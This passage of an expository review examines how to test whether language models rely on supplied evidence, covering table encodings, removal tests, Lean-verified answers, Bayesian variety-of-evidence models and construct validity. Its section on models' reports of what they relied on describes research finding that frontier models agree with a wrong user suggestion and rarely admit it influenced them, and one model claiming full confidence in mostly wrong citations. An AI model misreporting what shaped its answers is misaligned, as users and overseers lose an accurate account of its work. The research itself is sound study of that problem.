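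Larger models show the same pattern. When prompted to reason step by step, Qwen3-VL-32B named the right cells for 59.0% of the Markdown tables and 70.1% of the images, but only 1.0% of the JSON tables. No model, up to 38 billion parameters, scored above about 1.5% on JSON. The JSON score therefore probably measures the ability to convert to spreadsheet coordinates more than the ability to find evidence. A fairer test would let models cite fields by name, such as "the Cost field of the North lorry's record".

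The models' stated confidence would not have exposed the problem. Given one worked example, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model reported complete confidence in its JSON citations, but only 0.6% of them were correct.

Differences between evidence types can thus be partly due to encoding. Models might cite JSON tables far less well than prose, but this wouldn't show that they can't cite tables, since the same tables as images would give a much smaller gap. Canedo's seven encodings of one graph also affected citations and answers differently. A language model always receives a table or graph in some encoding, so separating the effects of evidence type and encoding requires varying both. A tester could write the depot's costs as sentences, as a Markdown table, as JSON records and as triples, and do the same for other facts. If scores changed with the notation regardless of the facts, the change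 would be an effect of encoding. Some differences would remain in any notation. A total would still depend on there being no further rows, and only a program could be run.

Editing the evidence avoids the trouble with coordinates because the model doesn't have to name a cell. If a tester deletes the lorry's repair from each version, the answer should fall from 100 to 40 in all of them. *VITAB-A* changed only the colours and fonts of the images. It also gave the models the correct answer before they pointed to cells, so it can't show which cells they use when they work out an answer themselves.

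### Models' reports of what they relied on

A model's own account of what it relied on would be convenient if it were accurate, since the same question can be asked about any evidence. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, checked such accounts against a removal test. They gave models a question together with a piece of information $s$ that points to a particular answer $a_s$, for example a user's suggestion. The model gave its answer $a$ and ended with a line naming any supplied information the answer depended on, or "none". The researchers then asked the question four more times without $s$ and counted how many of those answers matched $a_s$. With that count as $c$, the influence of $s$ is

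$$
\text{Influence}(s)=
\begin{cases}
1 & \text{if } a \text{ matches } a_s \text{ and } c \le 1\\
0 & \text{if } a \text{ does not match } a_s \text{ or } c \ge 3\\
\text{unscored} & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

In one case, a user wrongly suggested that Patrick Duffy played J.R. Ewing in *Dallas*, and the model agreed. Without the suggestion, it answered "Bobby Ewing" in all four runs, so the suggestion was influential. In another, a user correctly suggested that a game of Monopoly has 32 houses, and the model agreed. It also answered 32 in all four runs without the suggestion, so the suggestion was non-influential. The final line is accurate if it lists the suggestion as an influence in the first case but not in the second.

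Zhou and colleagues tested eleven frontier models in October 2026 on 1,708 questions with user suggestions. Their balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on influential and non-influential cases, so a model that always or never credits the suggestion scores 0.50. The eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Five of them show the range:

| Model | Credited influential suggestions (%) | Credited non-influential suggestions (%) | Balanced accuracy |
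|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | 23 | 0.66 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17 | 4 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 | 2 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71 | 65 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

Most of these models rarely admit that a suggestion changed their answer, while GPT-5 mini credits suggestions almost regardless of their effect.

The researchers then trained four open models on their own answers, replacing only the final line with what the removal test had shown. Balanced accuracy on a set of 105 questions rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for Qwen3-8B, and the other three models reached 0.85 to 0.90. Part of this is easy to achieve, because models rarely adopt a wrong suggestion unless it influenced them. A rule that attributes the answer to the suggestion whenever the two match would therefore score 0.76 to 0.89. That rule is no better than chance among answers that agree with the suggestion, but Qwen3-8B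 rose from 0.49 to 0.77 on those answers, so it evidently learned more than to notice agreement.

The results also depended on which part of the output the training targeted. After Qwen3-8B was trained to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning, its balanced accuracy was 0.74 in the reasoning but stayed at 0.50 in the final line.

To see whether this ability transfers, they delivered the same suggested answers in other ways. The full training covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and another AI's answers. The last three rows of this table are kinds of information that Qwen3-8B never saw in training:

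| Kind of information | Untrained | Trained on user suggestions only | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggestion | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Tool output | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Another AI's answer | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Question metadata | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Claimed expertise | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| System-prompt note | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Training on user suggestions alone made the model's reports on tool outputs much worse. The model learned to credit either "your suggested answer" or nothing, and it reported "none" in 63 of the 75 validation cases where a tool output was influential. The full training improved reports on metadata and claimed expertise but barely helped with notes in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message). With other wording, the gain on metadata fell from 0.24 to 0.04.

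These kinds of information differ less than documents, tables, graphs and code do. The tool output, for example, is a sentence reporting the top result of a web search. In the experiment closest to ordinary documents, which used longer passages arguing for a wrong answer, balanced accuracy rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84. Nobody has shown that a model trained this way could report whether it relied on a table row or a line of code.

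That would require changing the definition, which assumes that each piece of information points to its own answer. The lorry's row doesn't point to 100 without the van's. The definition also has a problem with redundant evidence. If two passages both state the answer, each would count as non-influential, and the "accurate" report would be "none", even for a model that can't answer without them. This case never arose in the experiments with several pieces of information, because the pieces conflicted. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that "non-influential" means only that the answer didn't change, and that a user may misread "none" as proof that the model answered from its own knowledge.

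They still treat rerunning the model as the reference standard. A single extra run without the suggestion reproduced their four-run labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, which is slightly inflated because that run was one of the four. The removal procedure was the same for every kind of information in the table, while the models' reports varied widely. But a system prompt or a tool output in the middle of an agent's work may be impossible to remove without changing the task.

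### Translating every claim into one formal language

Another way to get a single test is to give all claims the same form before checking them. *From Prompts to Proof Obligations* (2026) proposes attaching a "formal sidecar" to an answer, which states exactly what the answer claims, which source it covers, what counts as evidence, what remains to be proved and when the system must decline to answer. Ren (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*, built a system of this kind called EG-VAR. It uses Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. For the depot question it would work like this:

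1. A language model translates the question into a formal goal: find the sum of Cost over the rows where Site is North and Kind is repair.
2. The model requests a calculation. A separate program runs it on the table and records the query and the result. The model can't create such a record itself.
3. A rule written in advance for this table connects stored values to facts about the world, for instance by stating that the sum of the Cost cells is the amount spent. Ren calls these rules lifts.
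4. The model writes a proof that the recorded result and the rule establish the goal. If Lean accepts it, the system publishes the answer with the proof. Otherwise the system tries again, and eventually abstains.

This would catch the clerk who added the wrong two rows. The recorded result would be 100, but it would be for rows where the site is South or the kind is fuel, so the proof wouldn't match the goal.

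The model might still have guessed 100 before requesting anything, and then looked for a proof. But if the lorry's repair had cost 75, Lean would have rejected a proof of 100. A verified answer from the whole system therefore depends on the table, even if the model's first guess came from elsewhere.

Ren tested this dependence by overwriting table values, in one case changing Egypt's population to 12. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model, looked up Egypt and Yemen with ordinary tools, received 12 and 25,252,000, and answered in all three runs that Egypt had the larger population. With EG-VAR, it answered Yemen every time. Across 20 questions on tables with such extreme changes, Sonnet followed the table on 16 with the same ordinary tools and on all 20 with EG-VAR. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the table on all 20 with tools alone, so not every model needs the proof check. Sonnet may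 have taken a population of 12 for a mistake, which would be sensible outside an experiment. EG-VAR certifies that an answer follows from the table but does not check the table itself for errors.

Ren tested only tables. Ren argues that a knowledge graph should need less preparation because its entities and relations are already labelled. But the rules for a graph would have to spell out assumptions that are often left implicit with tables. For example, the depot rule assumes that the ledger is complete, and an equivalent rule for a graph would have to state whether the graph is complete. Ordinary prose would be harder because someone would first have to decide what each sentence claims, which is the same judgement that entailment checks are meant to make.

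In *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, Bowers and Ludäscher doubt that one standard suits every field. They propose a shared workflow of generating an answer with evidence, verifying it and looking for gaps, but the evidence differs by field. To show that 474,397,531 is prime, an AI system produced a proof that Lean could check. For a case before the U.S. Supreme Court, it produced a map of 40 legal arguments, showing which ones attack or support others. They deliberately set aside how the AI reached its answer, so their proposal addresses whether the evidence supports the answer, not whether the AI relied on it.

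Their legal example also shows that a formal check may establish little. The AI wrote a program to verify its map, and the program reported that the arguments were in a consistent chronological order. As printed in the paper, the program reads which brief each argument comes from but never compares dates, so it would print the same message for any order.

In EG-VAR, Lean checks the proof, so mistakes tend to arise before that step. A companion abstract, *EG-VAR* (2026), sorts verified but wrong answers by whether the fault lies in the recorded evidence, the deduction or the translation into Lean. With goals prepared in advance, the system answered 120 of 120 table questions correctly, against 114 for the same model with the same tools. Some of that advantage came from the prepared goals, which had already resolved ambiguities such as whether "which time" meant a date or a time of day.

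When Sonnet translated the questions itself, 101 of the 120 answers were right. In eight cases the system gave no answer, and in five it chose a different but defensible reading. Two disagreements came from errors in the benchmark. The remaining four (3.3%) were mistranslations that Lean accepted. Ren gives a rate of 1.7% for Claude Opus, but this appears to come from rerunning only the nine questions that Sonnet had mistranslated or given up on. Opus might have made new mistakes on the others.

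Sonnet mistranslated a question about the difference in "total goals" between two football players. The table had columns for league goals and total goals, and Sonnet chose league goals, so Lean certified 6 when the answer was 7. Sonnet also left out "top five" when translating a question about the average value of the top five oil and gas companies. A faulty lift can cause similar errors, and would affect every question that uses it.

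Lean would also certify 100 if a model translated the depot's "repairs" as "anything except fuel". A reader could catch the mistake by comparing the formal condition with the question, but only if they can read Lean.

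## Is a conclusion safer when different kinds of evidence or different tests agree?

A reader who can't check a Lean proof could, for example, compare the certified total with invoices from the garages that did the repairs. If the invoices also add up to 100, the total seems safer than it would after a second run of the same proof. Philosophers of science call the general idea the variety-of-evidence thesis. *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, by Claveau and Grenier, defines it as the claim that more diverse evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. These other things include how probable the hypothesis was beforehand and how strong each piece of evidence is alone.

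The thesis can apply to a hypothesis about the depot or about a model. If a table and a document both list North's repair spending as 100, North probably did spend 100. If a removal test and a substitution test both indicate that a model took its answer from the lorry's row, it probably did. These conclusions are independent, because the table and the document can agree even if the model read neither, and a model can rely on a row that contains a wrong figure.

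In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann described a model in which the thesis that a conclusion is safer when different kinds of evidence or different tests agree sometimes fails. Some philosophers had thought they could prove this thesis from the rules of probability.

### Two reports from one source, or one each from two

Bovens and Hartmann ask whether a second positive report should come from the same source as the first or from a new one. In a simple version of their model, a source is reliable with probability $r$. A reliable source gives a positive report if the claim is true and a negative one if it is false. An unreliable source gives a positive report with probability $a$ whether or not the claim is true, as if it tossed a weighted coin each time.

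If the claim is true, one source can give two positive reports either because it is reliable or because its coin came up positive twice. If the claim is false, only the coin can produce them. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the reports are if the claim is true than if it is false:

$$\text{One source: } \frac{r+(1-r)a^2}{(1-r)a^2} = 1+\frac{r}{(1-r)a^2}$$

Two independent sources each have their own chance of being reliable, so the ratio for a single report is squared:

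$$\text{Two sources: } \left(\frac{r+(1-r)a}{(1-r)a}\right)^2 = \left(1+\frac{r}{(1-r)a}\right)^2$$

With $r = 0.2$, which of these is larger depends on $a$:

| Chance that an unreliable source gives a positive report | Two reports from one source | One report from each of two sources |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26 | 12.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.25 |

If the claim had a 50% probability beforehand, a ratio of 26 raises it to 96% and a ratio of 12.25 raises it to 92%. So when $a$ is 0.1, the less varied evidence confirms the claim more.

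This happens because agreement also affects how much we should trust the source. When $a$ is 0.1, an unreliable source seldom gives a positive report and very seldom gives two. The first positive report raises the probability that the source is reliable from 20% to 56%, and a second from the same source raises it to 93%. If the two reports come from different sources, each source ends up only 66% likely to be reliable. When $a$ is 0.5, an unreliable source often gives two positive reports, so two from one source raise the probability that it is reliable to only 33%, and a second source is better.

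One source confirms more if and only if $(1-r)(1-a)$ is greater than one half, which requires both $r$ and $a$ to be below one half. Bovens and Hartmann derive the same condition in their full model, where the source reports on a testable consequence of the hypothesis rather than on the hypothesis itself.

### Sources that repeat their mistakes

Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects that scientific sources seldom fail at random. Suppose an economist calculates the correlation between unemployment benefits and unemployment, then runs the same command again. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, getting the same result twice is a reason to trust the method. But economists mostly worry that a third factor produces the correlation, which would affect both calculations equally.

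Physicists had a similar problem in 2011, when the OPERA experiment seemed to show neutrinos travelling faster than light. Claveau argues that repeating the experiment exactly and getting the same result would have convinced nobody, because any hidden fault would have affected the repeat too. The ICARUS experiment could provide better evidence because it used a different detector, although it shared OPERA's neutrino beam. The official explanation was eventually a defect in OPERA's detector.

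In Claveau's model, an unreliable source has a fixed bias, so its reports are either always positive or always negative. Once a source has reported positively on a claim, it is certain to do so again, so a second report from it adds nothing. In this model, two fully independent sources always confirm a claim more than one source does. With $r = 0.2$ and $a = 0.1$, the likelihood ratio is 12.25 for two independent sources but stays at 3.5 for one source, however often it repeats its report.

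Tests on language models can have both random and systematic errors. A model's answers vary from run to run, so a changed answer after a deletion may be due to chance, and repeating the test helps rule that out. But a scoring program that wrongly matches "1982" inside "1982-83" will make the same mistake in every run, so running the test 20 times won't correct it.

### Sources that are only partly independent

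OPERA and ICARUS were partly independent because they shared a beam but not a detector. Claveau extended the model to such cases and found that the thesis can fail there too, because making the sources slightly more independent sometimes lowers confirmation. This happens only if each source has less than about an 18% chance of being reliable.

Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, found that Claveau's measure of partial independence gives negative probabilities for some combinations of values. In one case, the probability that one source is reliable while the other is biased toward positive reports is −0.03%.

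Landes proposes a simpler measure of independence that mixes the two extremes. At a degree of 0.3, the sources are fully independent with probability 0.3 and otherwise behave as a single source. With this measure, Claveau's exceptions disappear but Bovens and Hartmann's remain. The mixing rules out new exceptions at intermediate degrees. As independence increases, the numerator and denominator of the likelihood ratio each change at a constant rate, so the ratio can't rise and then fall.

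Landes's objection doesn't remove all of Claveau's exceptions, because in some of them every probability stays positive. Landes attributes these exceptions to the odd path that Claveau's measure takes between full dependence and full independence. That may be right, but the mathematics can't determine how real sources become more independent. The dispute has little practical importance if it concerns only sources that are at least 82% likely to be unreliable.

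### Testing different consequences

Some exceptions are harder to dismiss. Evidence can vary by coming from independent sources or by concerning different consequences of the hypothesis. Claveau and Grenier show that testing a different consequence can backfire even when the source is probably reliable.

One of their numerical examples can be put in medical terms. A patient has a 50% chance of having a disease. Two blood markers each occur in 33% of people with the disease and 1% of people without it, independently of each other. The machine that tests for them is 75% likely to be reliable. If it is faulty, it has a 33% chance of giving a positive result for everything, and otherwise it gives a negative result for everything.

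A positive result for one marker raises the probability of disease from 50% to 79%. Testing the same marker again leaves it at 79%, but a positive result for the other marker lowers it to 67%. Only about 11% of people with the disease have both markers, so positive results for both suggest that the machine is stuck on positive. The probability that it is stuck this way rises from 39% after the first result to 67% after the second. Using a second, independent machine reduces this problem but doesn't always remove it. In another of Claveau and Grenier's examples, with independent sources, testing one consequence twice gives a probability of 85%, while testing two consequences gives 79%.

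Landes's criticism doesn't affect these examples, because they involve only full independence or none. Still, testing different consequences with independent sources always confirms more in this model than repeating one test with one source. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is acceptable as a rule of thumb. Under the least favourable interpretation they examined, a small increase in variety failed to help for about 28% of the possible combinations of values. This figure isn't the chance of being misled, because nobody knows how often each combination occurs in practice.

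### Error and bias in the same model

Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, summarize a model that excludes two extreme cases, sources that never make a mistake and sources that ignore the truth entirely. Reliable sources in the model make random errors, while unreliable ones give positive reports too often but still respond to the truth to some extent. Osimani and Landes have in mind drug trials whose sponsors want a favourable result.

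In this model, the better choice depends on whether a positive report is stronger evidence when it comes from an unbiased source or a biased one, regardless of how likely the bias is. Suppose, with invented figures, that an unbiased trial reports a benefit 80% of the time when a drug works and 5% of the time when it doesn't, a ratio of 16. If a biased trial does so 95% and 30% of the time, its ratio is only 3.2, and positive results from two independent trials are stronger evidence than positive results from two trials by one team. Repeating the trial with the same team is better only if the biased trial has the higher ratio. Rates of 100% and 6% would give it a ratio of about 16.7, but few people would worry about a bias that made positive results more trustworthy.

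The three models disagree mainly about how unreliable sources behave:

| Model | What an unreliable source does | When two reports from one source confirm more |
|---|---|---|
| Bovens and Hartmann | Gives positive reports at random | When $(1-r)(1-a)$ is above one half |
| Claveau | Always gives the same report | Never |
| Osimani and Landes | Gives positive reports too often, but responds to the truth | When a biased source's positive reports are the more telling ones |

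These results support preferring independent sources when people already trust them fairly well and worry mainly about hidden bias. They give less support to checking many different consequences of a claim with a single doubtful source.

### A document copied from the table

Whether two pieces of evidence are independent depends on where they came from, and their type is a poor guide to that. Suppose the haulage firm's annual report, like its ledger, puts North's repairs at 100. The report is a document and the ledger is a table, but if an accountant copied the figure from the ledger, any mistake in it is now in both. A spreadsheet of the garages' invoices would be a much better check, even though it is also a table.

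A copied report can still add evidence, as an example in *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) shows. You think there is a 50% chance of a storm tomorrow, and your friends Alex and Jessie each tell you what a weather forecast predicted. Forecasts are right 80% of the time, and the figures imply that each friend also passes on a forecast correctly 80% of the time. Alex's report of a storm raises your estimate to 68%. If Jessie then reports a storm too, your estimate rises to 82% if they heard different forecasts, but only to 76% if they heard the same one.

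Jessie's report still helps in the second case because it makes it less likely that Alex misheard. But your belief can't exceed 80%, no matter how many more friends report the same forecast, because the forecast is right only 80% of the time. Two reports of separate forecasts are therefore better evidence than a thousand reports of the same one. Similarly, the annual report can be evidence that nobody has altered the ledger's total since the accountant copied it, but it can't show that the ledger was right.

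Sources can also depend on each other because they communicate or have the same training, and each kind of dependence needs a different model. Pilditch and colleagues report that people often overlook the redundancy in shared evidence but seem to judge the effect of shared backgrounds more accurately.

They also consider the case where you hear only from Danny, who has talked to both friends. They calculate that Danny's report has the same effect on your belief whether the friends heard one forecast or two. They say this is because they described Danny's behaviour the same way in both cases, but it also depends on the numbers they chose. Danny predicts a storm 30% of the time if neither friend does, 50% if one does and 70% if both do, so each friend's storm prediction adds 20 points regardless of what the other predicts. If Danny predicted a storm only when both friends did, his report would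 be stronger evidence when they had heard separate forecasts.

Their broader point still holds, because the calculation requires knowing how Danny combines the reports. Similarly, a reader who sees only a chatbot's summary of ten web pages needs to know whether the pages copied each other and whether the chatbot accounted for any copying.

### How language models count repeated reports

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested whether language models take it into account. They gave 13 models 500 fictional scenarios in which sources reported on a question such as who had custody of an object. Some tasks had a correct answer, such as which source had been right more often. In the others, the evidence didn't settle the answer, so the researchers measured how much the models' choices shifted when one feature of the evidence changed.

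In one series of changes, they first repeated a report. They then had a second speaker relay the same underlying record, and finally traced the second speaker's message to a separate record. These are the shifts at each step for six of the models, in percentage points, on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios:

| Model | Same report repeated | Second speaker, same record | Second speaker, separate record |
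|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 4.3 | 14.0 | 26.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |

The separate record produced the largest shift in all 11 models with figures for this series. It should matter most, because the relays passed on records faithfully and added no observations of their own. GPT-5.4 came closest to shifting only for the separate record. Claude Opus 4.7 shifted as much for the repetition and the relay combined as for the separate record. GPT-6 Sol shifted in the opposite direction when a report was repeated, perhaps because it treated the repetition as suspicious, but Zhang and colleagues don't test this.

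The effect of separate records on GPT-6 Sol's choices also depended on what else varied. In another set of comparisons, which also varied the sources' past accuracy and the quality of the evidence, separate records shifted its choices by only 0.7 points. Past accuracy shifted them by 94.3 points, which probably limited how much any other factor could shift them.

A model can identify which source has the better record without using that information to choose between sources. In one test, two sources disagreed, and one had been right in seven of eight earlier reports while the other had been right in four. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better source 99.5% of the time, but exchanging the two histories never changed its choice. GPT-6 Sol identified the better source every time, and exchanging the histories always changed its choice. The exchange is a substitution test applied to a source's track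 record, and it revealed a difference between the models that asking which source was better would not have revealed.

Instructions can change how much a fact affects a model. When Zhang and colleagues added a principle for weighing evidence to an organized summary of the facts, the effect of a separate record on Qwen3.5-9B rose from 36.2 to 58.2 points. The principle hardly changed the effect of past accuracy on that model, but greatly increased it on two larger Qwen models.

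The scenarios gave models the information needed to trace each message to its record. On the web, a model usually has to infer that two articles rewrite the same press release, so these results may overstate how well models discount copied reports in ordinary use.

### When two tests agree about reliance

Two tests can agree and still be wrong, as with the clerk who added the wrong two rows. The clerk passes both a support check and a sufficiency test because the cited 40 and 60 add up to 100. The tests use different methods, but since the clerk passes both for the same reason, the second pass adds almost no evidence that the clerk used those rows.

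Two removal tests can have a similar problem. One tester might delete the lorry's row and another might blank out its cells. If a note below the table repeats the lorry's cost, the answer may stay at 100 in both tests, even if the system had been using the row. The testers would agree that the row didn't matter, but only because neither had removed the note. This is like one of Claveau's biased sources, which gives the same wrong report every time someone consults it.

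A small shared fault can remove most of the value of a second test. Suppose a removal test and a substitution test each detect reliance in 80% of cases where it exists and wrongly report it in 10% of cases where it doesn't (these figures are invented). One positive result has a likelihood ratio of 8. If the tests' errors are independent, two positive results have a ratio of 64. But if half of each test's false alarms come from a fault in a shared scoring program, the ratio for two positive results is only about 12.

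Testers can reduce shared faults by scoring the two tests with different programs, but faults that come from editing the evidence are harder to avoid. Removal and substitution both give the model an altered table, and the model may react to the alteration itself. A log of the database query that the system ran involves no alteration, so it can mislead testers only in other ways, such as when the model ignored the query's result.

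Testers can also check a test's accuracy directly, which Bovens and Hartmann call calibration. For example, they could run a removal test on two simple programs. One adds the North repairs with a known query, whose provenance shows which rows the total depends on, and the other always prints 100. The test should distinguish the two. Good results would justify more trust in the test before anyone uses it on a language model, though language models may cause errors that simple programs don't.

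### Robustness and disagreement

A result is robust if several methods that rest on different assumptions all lead to it. *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt, 1981) traces the practice of seeking such agreement back to Aristotle, and opens with Charles Peirce's comparison of good reasoning to a cable. A chain is no stronger than its weakest link, but a cable can be strong even if each fibre is slender, provided there are enough of them. A verified answer from EG-VAR is more like a chain, because one mistranslation can make it wrong. Adding up the invoices separately would provide another check on the answer.

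Wimsatt also quotes the biologist Richard Levins: "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies". The "lies" are simplified models, and Levins's remark depends on their being independent. Models that share an assumption may agree because of it. Defenders of robustness recognize this danger and call such agreement pseudo-robustness.

Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, points out that arguments from robustness, which rely on agreement between different methods, can lead to false conclusions. Stegenga is more worried about discordance, where different methods give conflicting results. Scientists often face this, and they can't use the principle that agreement strengthens a conclusion to decide which method to believe. They also can't just count methods, because three that share a fault may deserve less weight than one without it.

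Defenders reply that the search for agreement is still useful, because disagreement prompts scientists to look for its cause. OPERA's anomaly supports this reply. Physicists explained its conflict with ICARUS by finding a defect in OPERA's detector, while averaging the two results would have given a meaningless speed. But Stegenga's objection still applies when nobody can find the cause.

Tests of reliance often conflict for reasons that testers can investigate. Suppose a model still answers "Berlin" after a tester deletes the document that names Germany's capital, but answers "Hamburg" when the document says the capital is Hamburg. The model may use the document when it is present and fall back on memory only when it is gone, so it would be a mistake to average the two results and say that the model half relied on the document. The tester can check this explanation by asking about an invented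 country.

When a table and a document conflict, a reader also needs to know why before weighing one against the other. If the ledger gives 100 for North's repairs and the annual report gives 110, the ledger may be wrong because it lacks an invoice, or the two figures may measure different things because the report counts road tax as a repair. A third document that also gives 110 wouldn't help if its author had copied the annual report, but an itemized list of the garages' bills could show which explanation is right.

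## Is reliance one concept or several?

Like the ledger and the annual report, two tests can disagree about whether an answer relied on a row because one is faulty, or because they measure different things that people happen to call reliance. There are four positions on this:

1. Reliance is one concept, and one test can detect it in any type of evidence.
2. Reliance is one concept, but each evidence type needs a different test.
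3. Reliance is a family of related concepts.
4. People use one word for separate concepts.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) come close to using a single test in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They score every token in the input to their language model, Steerling-8B, by how much the output changes when a blank replaces that token. The procedure is the same for a sentence, a table cell and a line of code. If a test like this predicted the results of all the others, there would be little reason to keep the others. But one test can miss differences that matter. On the depot table, a query that adds every vehicle cost below 65 reacts to deletions exactly as the correct query does, so testers have to change or add a row to distinguish the two.

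Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, recommend using several tests for one concept, which they call "multiple operationalism". They were writing about psychological tests, but the approach also suits reliance on evidence, because testers have to edit tables, documents, graphs and code in different ways. The view that reliance is one concept gains support if different tests agree wherever both apply, apart from exceptions that testers can explain, for instance by showing that a model answered from memory. Unexplained exceptions count against that view.

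*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) states both remaining positions. It is about whether a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, is faithful. The paper calls faithfulness "a family of related constructs", but also describes what different classifiers measure as "distinct constructs that happen to share the same label". These claims differ because tests of related constructs should partly agree as a result of what the constructs have in common, while tests of unrelated ones should agree only by chance or because of a shared flaw.

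An earlier study put the faithfulness of DeepSeek-R1 at 39%, while the paper's two classifiers gave 74.8% and 94.8%. This gap doesn't show that the concepts differ, because the measures may score the same concept on different scales, or one of them may be inaccurate. Checking whether the classifiers rank the same answers as more faithful would be more informative.

### Rulers, light and shrinking clay

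The physicist Percy Bridgman held something close to the view that these are separate concepts. His laboratory reached pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone had before, and every existing gauge failed, so he had to devise new ways to measure pressure. In 1927 he wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations", a view now called operationalism. Hasok Chang describes how Bridgman applied it to length in *Operationalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009). People measure the distance to a goalpost with a ruler but the distance to the moon by timing light, so Bridgman held that there are strictly two concepts of length. Scientists may keep one name if the two methods give the same numbers wherever both work, but he considered this only a practical convenience.

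On a strict reading of operationalism, deleting a sentence and deleting a graph edge would define different concepts of reliance, and so would deleting a table row and blanking its cells. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that operationalism would multiply concepts endlessly and prevent scientists from giving a simple, unified account of nature. Donald Gillies emphasized that a test can't be wrong if it defines what it measures. A removal test without a control would then be a perfect measure of "reliance according to removal without a control", and nobody would have a reason to add the control.

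Bridgman's caution is still useful, because he thought scientists should demonstrate that two methods measure one thing instead of assuming it. The history of temperature shows how hard that can be. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book of that name, gives readings from thermometers filled with three liquids:

| Mercury (°C) | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
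| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The thermometers agree at the two ends because their makers calibrated them there. An operationalist could say that each liquid defines its own kind of temperature. A realist would say that at most one liquid gives the true temperature, but finding out which one seems to require knowing the true temperature already. Testers of reliance have a similar problem, because they can't look up which answers relied on the evidence.

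Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, describe how scientists came to trust the thermometer over the sense of touch they had first used to check it. A column of mercury expanded in things that felt hotter, but observers agreed better about the mercury than about how hot something felt. Using the thermometer, scientists also found regularities, such as samples of one material melting at nearly the same reading. We could similarly come to trust a test of reliance over our intuitions if it made models' behaviour more predictable.

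Chang's main example of extending a concept is Josiah Wedgwood, an eighteenth-century potter whose kilns were too hot for mercury thermometers. Wedgwood noticed that clay shrinks at high temperatures and based a scale on the shrinkage. His scale started at red heat, above the boiling point of mercury, so the clay and mercury scales did not overlap. He later connected them through the expansion of silver, which he could measure at the top of the mercury scale and the bottom of the clay scale. This conversion gave an implausible 21,877°F for his air furnace.

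People believed that the clay and mercury scales measured the same property before anyone had a good theory of temperature. Chang attributes this partly to familiar operations that aren't measurements. Things get hotter the longer they stay in a fire, whether in a kiln or a kitchen, and hot things cool when left in cold air. The chemist John Frederic Daniell used this kind of knowledge to criticize Wedgwood's figures. He argued that silver melts soon after it becomes bright red, so its melting point couldn't be several times as high as red heat.

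Reliance supports much the same inferences for tables, documents, graphs and code. An auditor who learns that a source was wrong has to recheck every conclusion that relied on it, whether the source was an invoice, a ledger or a program. If a log shows that a model never opened a file and had no other access to its contents, a test that reports reliance on that file must be faulty. People can make these inferences without a numerical test. The similarity across evidence types is a good reason to start with one concept, though it doesn't show that the existing tests measure that concept.

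### The same depot facts in two forms

A study guide from the same course at NYU lists two conditions that Chang sets for extending a concept. The first is conformity, which means that a new measure should fit any meaning the concept already has in the new area. The second is overlap, which means that old and new measures should agree wherever both apply. For reliance, testers could create an overlap by writing the same facts in two forms, such as a table and sentences, and making matching edits to each. Changing or deleting the lorry's repair cost, or adding another North repair, should then change the sum of the recorded costs by the same amount in both.

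The two programs suggested earlier for calibration, one that adds the right costs and one that always prints 100, can serve as fixed points. Testers also need intermediate cases, because the three liquids agreed at their fixed points but differed by up to 24 degrees in between. One such case is a program that adds the right costs in half its runs and prints 100 in the rest. Its removal and substitution scores should both be one half in either form.

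A program that uses a stored 60 whenever the lorry's cost is missing would fail a removal test but pass a substitution test, whether the cost is in the document or the table. In this case the result depends on the test, not on the type of evidence.

Prose and code have less in common, since only code can be run. A table could link them, as silver linked Wedgwood's temperature scales, because testers can rewrite its rows as sentences or as a list of records in a program. But errors can build up across such a link, as they did in Wedgwood's furnace measurements.

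Some tools in a chain may not need to overlap. Cronbach and Meehl point out that physicists speak of the temperature of both the sun and a gas in a room, although they measure the two in entirely different ways. This works because a well-tested theory connects both measurements to one quantity. Cronbach and Meehl call such a set of connected laws a nomological network. The network for reliance has only rough rules, such as that changing the evidence should change an answer that relied on it unless there was a backup, and nothing like the theory of heat.

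### What correlations between tests could show

Psychologists call an attribute they can't observe directly a construct, and evidence that a test measures it is evidence of construct validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats the capabilities of language models as constructs. Different tests of the same construct should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and they should correlate more strongly than tests of different constructs do (discriminant validity).

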